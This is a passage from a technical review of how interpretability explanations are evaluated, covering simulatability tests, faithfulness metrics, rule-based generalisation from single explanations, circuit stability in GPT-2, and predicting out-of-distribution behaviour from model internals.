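| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, rewritten by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

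The attributions did carry some information about what influenced the model's output. For Llama 3 8B, quoting the most influential sentence from the passage produced a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence.

However, the published prompts for GPT-5 mini don't include the passage. An explanation could therefore help by supplying facts from the passage, even if it revealed nothing about how the model works. In one case, GPT-5 mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. When given the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage only covers an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

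This could also explain why a single word was useless and why rewriting a sentence removed most of its value, since the rewritten versions often left out details that might be needed to answer another question. It doesn't explain why adding the most influential word to the quoted sentence reduced the gain.

Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. As in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

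### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Using language models as predictors, or simulators, makes these tests cheap, but a simulator may already have enough information about the subject to predict outputs without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in ConSim, a test that some of them had introduced in 2025. The simulator receives 20 examples of a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts.

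A simulator that ignores the classifier and always gives the correct label will therefore score 50%. In fact, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when they had only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Even if they matched every one of the classifier's correct outputs, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

They could do this without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts tend to mislead both models.

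IMDB film reviews gave the clearest evidence that the simulators were mostly classifying the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. With only the task description and class names, every simulator matched the correct label more than 90% of the time, but across all the prompts they agreed with the classifier only 45–53% of the time. Instructing them to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered scores.

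Explanations made little difference. Poché and colleagues tested concepts found in the classifier's activations, attributions to words, and written reasons. Concepts helped most, but usually by only one to three points. One of the four simulators, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with almost every type of explanation than with none.

The quality of the concepts hardly mattered either. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another method described it as the opposite of words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Simulators scored 71.2% on average with each method's concepts.

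One version of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, which should force the simulator to rely on the examples and explanations. To test this, Poché and colleagues invented a useless explanation that gives the name of the predicted class as the reason for the output, so a biography classified as "surgeon" gets the explanation "surgeon". This had almost no effect when the class names were visible, but when they were hidden, it revealed that Class_0 meant surgeons, and the simulator could go back to classifying the biographies itself. The useless explanation then scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

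As with the shortcuts in feature scoring, a high score can therefore have little to do with the content an explanation is supposed to convey. Poché and colleagues recommend that any test that hides the class names include the useless explanation as a baseline, which a real method should have to beat. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not be enough, because a synonym could reveal them.

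They also recommend using more cases that the classifier gets wrong. If it is wrong on 80% of the test cases, a simulator that always gives the correct label will score only 20%. With two classes, however, a simulator that learns that the classifier is usually wrong can score 80% by always choosing the incorrect label.

Testing on difficult or unfamiliar tasks avoids some of these problems. Explanations helped most clearly when the classifier had to separate similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did less well on their own. Researchers should also use several simulators, prefer more capable ones, and repeat the runs enough times to measure the effect reliably. They should report the results and effect size for each simulator separately.

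Poché and colleagues tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters, and didn't let them reason before answering. Stronger simulators might make better use of explanations, though they would also be better at solving the tasks. The findings apply less directly to the study by Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors were often more capable and always knew how the model had answered a very similar case.

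### Does a gain show that an explanation is faithful?

Mayne and colleagues treat the normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. But an unfaithful explanation can help too. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from a patient's age but attributes its diagnoses to blood pressure. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so the explanation will often help an observer predict the diagnoses correctly. The mistake would show only in patients with an unusual combination, such as old age and low blood pressure, and such patients are rare in real data.

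Researchers could invent such patients, but artificial cases may be incoherent or unlike anything the model normally handles. Mayne and colleagues used an earlier method to generate altered cases from the breast cancer data, and some made no medical sense.

A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions, either because it contains nothing new to the predictor or because it is too complicated to use. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes might accurately describe how a model reached its answer without helping a doctor predict its next one. Conversely, predictors that use only past behaviour can forecast a model's successes and failures without describing its computation.

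A gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps a particular predictor on a particular kind of input, but weaker evidence about the computation. The best evidence about the computation in these studies is that models' own explanations had a small advantage over other models' explanations. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, also had the advantage.

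Other tests try to measure faithfulness more directly. Many of them change or delete the parts of the input that an explanation mentions and check whether the output changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that these tests do not suit self-explanations, because they rest on three assumptions that language models violate:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to apply when even a single model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs.
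- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A language model may instead rely on what it learned in training, and can go on predicting the sentiment of a review after researchers have deleted every word that expresses it.

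The last objection is the least convincing. If a model's explanation is that certain words determined its answer, but removing them doesn't change the answer, the natural conclusion is that the explanation was wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this themselves.

They do not discuss simulatability in detail because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people). Some of their objections also apply to it. Random answers lower the gain, although researchers can estimate by how much, as Mayne and colleagues did. Asking a model to explain itself can also change its answer, and the explanation may then not apply when the model isn't asked for one. However, simulatability tests do not require each part of the input to contribute independently, because the predictor can consider several changes together.

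Herrewijnen and colleagues would like researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make better decisions. For example, a doctor could weigh a model's reasons as arguments without assuming that they describe how the model reached its diagnosis. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on finding a reliable test of faithfulness.

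## From explanations of single inputs to claims about all inputs

When researchers explain an output, they seldom care only about that one input. They usually look at a few explanations, notice something they have in common, and conclude that the model generally works that way. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes a route from single instances to groups of instances, then to parts of the model, and finally to the whole model. Each step extends a conclusion to inputs that nobody has examined. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped most with cases very similar to the ones described, which is a reason for caution.

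### Turning an impression into a rule

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence that the model correctly called positive, the word "memorable" had the highest SHAP score, 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, while "for" had a score of −0.02. Scores from one sentence are not enough to conclude that the model generally relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on a whole test set, and might report, for example, that it is right on 97.6% of positive sentences. Zhou and colleagues wanted a similar check for conclusions drawn from explanations.

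They write each conclusion as a rule, which consists of a set of words and a range in which the scores of those words should fall. For a rule with a fixed range, three numbers describe its quality:

coverage = P(the rule applies to a random word)

validity = P(the score is in the range, given that the rule applies)

sharpness = 1 − P(a random word's score is in the range)

Sharpness is necessary because anyone can make a rule valid by widening its range. A range from −1 to 1 has a validity of 100% and a sharpness of zero.

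The rule drawn from "memorable" is that all words the dataset rates as more positive have scores of at least 0.48. It covers 1.6% of words and holds for only 3.1% of those. To raise its validity to 90.4%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which cut its sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. With a range that wide, 71.4% of all words would fit, regardless of their meaning.

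The first version failed so badly partly because "memorable" was an extreme case. It stood out because it had the highest score in its sentence, and only 0.2% of all words score that high. The conclusion about "for" was more accurate, but common grammatical words such as "the" and "of" scored between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then simulated researchers who inspected 1, 10 or 30 random sentences, and tested the resulting rules on 1,910 other sentences. Some started with a belief, such as "more positive words have higher scores", and adjusted it to fit the examples. Others used the range of the middle 90% of the scores they had seen, or wrote a separate rule for every word. The table gives the average validity of their rules.

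| Rule | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, from a belief | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Grammatical words, from a belief | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Positive words, from the scores seen | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Grammatical words, from the scores seen | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| A separate rule for every word | 41% | 68% | 78% |

More examples helped the researchers who followed the data, but did little for those who started from a belief. Even the best results are less impressive when compared with the baseline, which is the share of all words that would fit the rule. After 30 sentences, the data-based rule for positive words held 82% of the time, but its range was so wide that its baseline was 74%. The belief-based rule for positive words held only 66% of the time, but its baseline was 44%, so the belief contained some information. Writing a rule for every word produced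 more than 500 rules after 30 sentences, and these still covered only about half of the words in new sentences.

Zhou and colleagues also spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, using 300 sentences and software that tuned the rules' ranges. Together the rules covered every word and held for 89.4% of words in new sentences, compared with a baseline of about 74%. The researchers describe this as a crude understanding of the explanations.

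All of these rules are about SHAP scores. Given the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, a rule that correctly describes the scores may still not describe how the model would respond to a changed input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, avoid this problem by writing rules about the model's outputs. Their method is an early version of Anchor, which Hase and Bansal tested. The precision of a rule with condition c is

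P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn at random from inputs that meet c

where x is the input that the method is explaining. For a model that predicts income, one such rule is that people with no education beyond high school earn $50,000 or less. Two rules of this kind covered 65% of the people in the dataset with high precision.

The precision depends on how the researchers draw z. For a photograph of a zebra, Ribeiro and colleagues found a set of image patches that made the model answer "zebra" about 95% of the time when they filled the rest of the picture with pieces of random images. The figure could be different for ordinary photographs.

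### How many inputs to check

Suppose that a rule fails on a fraction q of inputs. If a researcher draws n inputs independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below ε, the researcher needs enough inputs that a rule with a failure rate of ε would pass the check no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

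| Failure rate to rule out | Random inputs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same calculation, a researcher who checks 10 random inputs and finds no exceptions can rule out failure rates above 26%. With 30 inputs the limit is 9.5%, and with one it is 95%.

If the researcher does find some failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper limit on the true rate. With 95% confidence, it is at most

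observed failure rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 1,000 inputs, the second term is 3.9 percentage points. Ribeiro and colleagues use bounds of this type to decide which condition to add to a rule without running the model more often than necessary. The inequality is looser than it needs to be when failures are rare. If a rule holds on all 1,000 inputs, the inequality gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, while the exact calculation gives 0.3%.

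These calculations assume that the researcher chose the rule before drawing the inputs. A rule that fails on 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of passing a check of 10 inputs, so if the researcher tries 100 such rules, about 35 will pass. To test 100 rules and be 95% confident that every rule that passes has a failure rate below 1%, the researcher needs 757 inputs instead of 299. Alternatively, the researcher can find a rule with one set of inputs and test it with another, as Zhou and colleagues did.

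The calculation doesn't work for hand-picked inputs. Suppose that 90% of the requests to a chatbot are ordinary, and that a rule about its refusals always holds for these but fails on half of the others, so that it fails on 5% of all requests. A researcher who checks 59 random requests has a 95% chance of finding an exception, but one who picks only ordinary requests could check a million without finding any. The formula would then give a tiny failure rate, which would be correct for ordinary requests but much too low for the chatbot's actual traffic.

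Published explanations, including Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs, are usually hand-picked in this sense. They can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

### Searching many explanations for a pattern

One thorough explanation can be enough to show that a model sometimes relies on something it shouldn't, but it is difficult to find the right input to explain. To find such inputs, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each output and used a computer to group similar ones. A person could then look at a few groups instead of thousands of images.

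One group of heatmaps for a horse classifier highlighted a corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and the classifier had learned to use it. The researchers confirmed this by removing the tag, after which the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and by pasting it onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then classified as a horse.

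Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) got much less encouraging results in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading signals in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations seldom did, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a signal that the model did not use.

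The two results are compatible. A tag that always appears in the same place produces similar heatmaps that are easy to group, and a person who sees the tag highlighted can tell at once that something is wrong. A blur spreads over the whole background and would produce no such group. A suspicious pattern is therefore a good reason to test the model, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the model has no such fault.

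### A circuit that works on average

A circuit for a task is already a general claim, because researchers find it by averaging over many prompts. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence that stops just before a name, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model prefers it to "John" more than 99% of the time.

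Wang and colleagues attributed this to 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name appears twice. Their output makes later heads pay less attention to the repeated name and copy the remaining name to the output. Other heads make the correct answer less likely, and a few take over the copying if the usual heads stop working.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of each head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three different names. They then measured the margin, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other one. The full model's margin averaged 3.56, and the circuit's average was within 0.46 of that, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

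Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the results behind this average vary widely between prompts. The circuit recovered more of the margin when the sentence began with the repeated name than when it began with the other name, as in the example above. On some prompts it recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the margin.

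Such huge percentages depend on how one averages. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.6. The average margins are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% by Wang and colleagues' method. But it recovers 87.5% on the first prompt and 600% on the second, which average to 344%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They occur when the model's own preference hardly changes between the prompt and its altered version, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, which answers the criticism that the circuit behaves wildly on some inputs. However, when a model barely prefers one name to the other, even a small gap can change the answer.

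Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore tested whether circuits give the same answers as the model, including its wrong ones. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit's average faithfulness, on a slightly different scale from the original, was 0.956.

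These figures imply that the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always picks the correct name would agree on 99.1%, without describing anything inside the model. The circuit's own error rate would be about 0.6%, close enough to the model's 0.9% to give a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-2 fails. But roughly four in five of the circuit's errors would be on prompts that the model gets right, and the circuit would be wrong about nearly all of the individual failures.

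Circuits that Zhang and colleagues found with automatic methods reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors in the same test. This is only partly because errors are rare. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet one circuit matched 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gaps on these questions shrank when the researchers compared prompts on which the model was about equally confident, but the gap for indirect objects remained. Exceptions included a circuit for completing Python documentation, which matched errors slightly more often than correct answers.

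The missing errors came partly from heads that the original circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Similar additions chosen at random reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

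One of the restored influences was the word for the object being given. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from this word with information from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original account, in which the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, gives no reason to expect the object to matter.

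### Do different prompts use different circuits?

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the prompts they happen to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from their original prompts, sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

number of connections in both / number of connections in either

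Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.561 across their models and tasks. Two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72 at that level. Rewording the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

Some of this instability comes from the search method, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of measuring it. Wu and colleagues developed a more principled estimate that gave equal or higher overlaps. But when Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect.

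Part of that variation depends on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs when they used it to intervene on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways.

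Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for indirect objects in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They used a different method, which traces what makes each attention head attend to a particular token. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended more on smaller changes in wording. The same heads often appeared in different groups of circuits but received different information, so a list of heads could look stable while the mechanism changed.

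These results seem to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after rewording. One possible explanation is that they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If two datasets contain similar mixtures of prompts, their average circuits can be similar even if the circuits for individual prompts differ.

Different circuits, however, do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using words that were common or rare in the models' training data. The 75 circuits they extracted contained different connections for common and rare words. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough to recover at least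 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The models used different components for the two tasks, and the tests detected this. To detect such differences, the tests had to keep only the specific connections in each circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, as many studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

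This weakens any argument that relies on low overlap alone, including part of Wu and colleagues' argument. It does not refute their conclusion, because changing word frequency is milder than changing the sentence template, and they also give an example of a circuit that failed to transfer. Researchers can settle such cases by testing each circuit on the other group's prompts.

### When the step to a general claim is sound

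To claim that a circuit explains how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects, a researcher needs to specify which prompts the claim covers, fix the circuit, and only then draw test prompts at random. The researcher also needs to compare the result with a baseline, such as a rule that always picks the correct name. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the circuit's agreement with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers, along with the number of prompts in each group, the size of the circuit and the method of replacing activations.

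Reporting results separately for errors and correct answers requires much larger samples. Because GPT-2 errs on about 0.9% of these prompts, a researcher would need about 34,000 random prompts to obtain 299 errors, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate among them. Researchers can save computation by running the model on many prompts and then testing the circuit on all of the errors but only some of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues did this, and gave the correct answers more weight so that their overall figures still described the full set.

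The same applies to templates, languages and any other groups that the claim is meant to cover. If one template makes up 1% of the prompts, a circuit could fail on it every time and lose only one percentage point of overall agreement. If the claim is that the model uses the same mechanism throughout, the researcher has to compare outputs and also intervene on the mechanism in each group to check that the effects are the same.

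Even a perfect random sample supports a claim only about the distribution it came from. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations, as researchers often do to make models easier to study. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on familiar data but matched them less well on inputs that differed systematically from that data, such as more deeply nested brackets. The simplified versions sometimes failed on new inputs that the originals handled correctly, though in other cases they did better than the originals.

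An explanation can still help researchers predict what will happen on new kinds of input. Since the indirect-object circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected that repeating both names would lead the model to make more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, and GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand the errors. Some heads attended to the second "Mary", which could not happen in the prompts the team had analysed. The circuit helped them choose which change to try, but they had to run the model to learn how often it would fail.

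## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

Testing an explanation on a random sample of inputs shows how well it holds for inputs of that kind, but a deployed model will also receive kinds of input that nobody sampled. Two models can agree on every input their developers have tried and still behave differently on new ones. Their test results would not reveal this difference, so researchers have looked for signs of it in the models' internals.

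*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024), a paper on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability can be a "test set for safety", which shows whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. This would work only if the analysis holds on inputs unlike those used to produce it. As preliminary encouragement, the paper reports that features from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images. However, the refusal feature described earlier appeared in an SAE trained on conversations but not in one trained on web text.

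### Two rules that fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, to label strings of brackets as true or false. They chose the training strings so that two different rules would label all of them correctly. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first j positions of a string of length n. The rules are

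counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `(()))` | False | False | Training |
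| `())(` | True | False | Unfamiliar test only |

The models had one to three layers and differed in width, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) and random seed. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 answered "false", as the nesting rule requires, at least 90% of the time, but only three did so every time. Changing only the random seed could change the percentage of "false" answers by more than 90 points.

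A further 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled an unfamiliar string true if its first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it mislabels half of the false ones, and no test on those strings would have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings.

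### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings. Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, and each attention head splits the marker's attention among the earlier positions. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation.

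A head tracks violations on a string if all the violations get more attention than all the other positions, or if they all get less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions. They expected hierarchical heads to be a sign of the nesting rule, because a model that uses this rule needs to detect violations somehow and a model that only counts does not.

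The prediction was correct. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. Of the models that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

A model's training settings also affect which rule it learns, so Li and colleagues compared predictions from the heads with predictions from the settings alone. They measured AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, on models they had not used to fit the predictors.

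| Information used | Random held-out models | Models with a held-out combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Predictions were better without the internals when models with the same settings had already been seen. The internals helped when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. The five statistics, such as the share of attention that goes to the last tenth of the string, don't use the idea of a violation, but they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The prediction therefore required information from inside the model, but not the researchers' interpretation of the heads.

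Li and colleagues also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

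The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of their attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one such head, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that 53 models mostly followed the rule, so predicting that every model would do so would be right for 67% of them. Predicting it only for models with such a head would be right for 72%.

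### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

Most hierarchical heads in the bracket models fall into two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones. Otherwise, they give more attention to the other positions. Both types were evidence of the nesting rule.

To test whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads helped to carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so their attention patterns had apparently been suppressing the rule even though they predicted its use. Ablating one head at a time gave similar but weaker results.

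The researchers found this reversal only when they classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. This may be partly because about a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a head can accompany a rule and also work against it, but not that the heads used for the successful predictions usually did so.

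In the English models, ablating the predictive heads changed average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

Li and colleagues also found that making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed behaviour on unfamiliar strings substantially. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across models. They suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that make up for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. If larger models are similar, an ablation on ordinary prompts could make a component look unimportant even though the model depends on it for other inputs.

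### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found causal analysis much more useful. They tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B's answers were correct. For each task, they started with an algorithm proposed in earlier research and looked for the part of the model's activations that holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results, which they call a causal variable.

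One of their tasks was the indirect-object task from the previous section, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The causal variable is the position of the right answer (here Mary, the first name mentioned). To locate it, Huang and colleagues searched for a subspace of the activations whose contents, when replaced with those from another prompt, should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

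Their first method, counterfactual simulation, transfers the causal variable from a new prompt into prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose one of these is "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice gave a ball to", which the model completes with "Tom". If the model has correctly worked out that the answer to the Mary and John prompt is the first name, transferring that result should change "Tom" to "Alice". The researchers repeat this with k prompts and calculate

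score = (number of transfers that give the expected answer) / k

A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no transfers. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the value of the causal variable, such as "first" or "second", from the model's activations, and use the probability of the most likely value as the score. When the score is low, they predict that the model's answer is wrong.

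Huang and colleagues compared these methods with linear probes trained to recognise correct answers and with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its own answer. They tested five tasks, each with two changes that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for one change per task, using the best version of any method that had several.

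| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects (names from another language) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts (different worked examples) | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
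| Multiple-choice questions (distracting text) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction (longer prompt) | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing did less well, averaging 0.75 across the ten changes, barely above the 0.72 from the model's confidence in the first few tokens of its answer.

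The probes give a fairer test of whether causal features matter, because they use the same method and differ only in location. Across the ten changes, probes averaged 0.78 on causal variables, 0.71 on the last token of the prompt and 0.68 on activations outside the causal variable. Many features predicted correct answers on familiar prompts, but few still did after the change, and those few were mostly causal.

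The advantage was greatest where the researchers knew the algorithm well. But on familiar multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except their format, the model's confidence did better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 versus 0.785).

Huang and colleagues also had an easier problem than Li and colleagues in one respect, because they examined the model's activations while it processed the unfamiliar prompt. Their approach could help a company catch wrong answers as the model produces them. The predictors that Li and colleagues tested need only a model's activity on familiar strings, so a developer could in principle use them to anticipate failures before release. However, Li and colleagues fitted some of these predictors using other models' known behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. Like Huang and colleagues' method, *Understanding Generalization through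 Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) relies on the unfamiliar inputs themselves. It reports that the more a model's internal decision patterns on new inputs differ from those in training, the more its performance falls.

### Does understanding require finding the cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues think an interpretation can be worth having if it predicts behaviour, even if it doesn't identify a cause. They compare their position to instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. Scientific realists think theories should also describe what really exists.

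Li and colleagues point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can trigger a cell's defences against tumours, so the surviving cells disproportionately have faulty defences. Ablating part of a neural network may have similar side effects.

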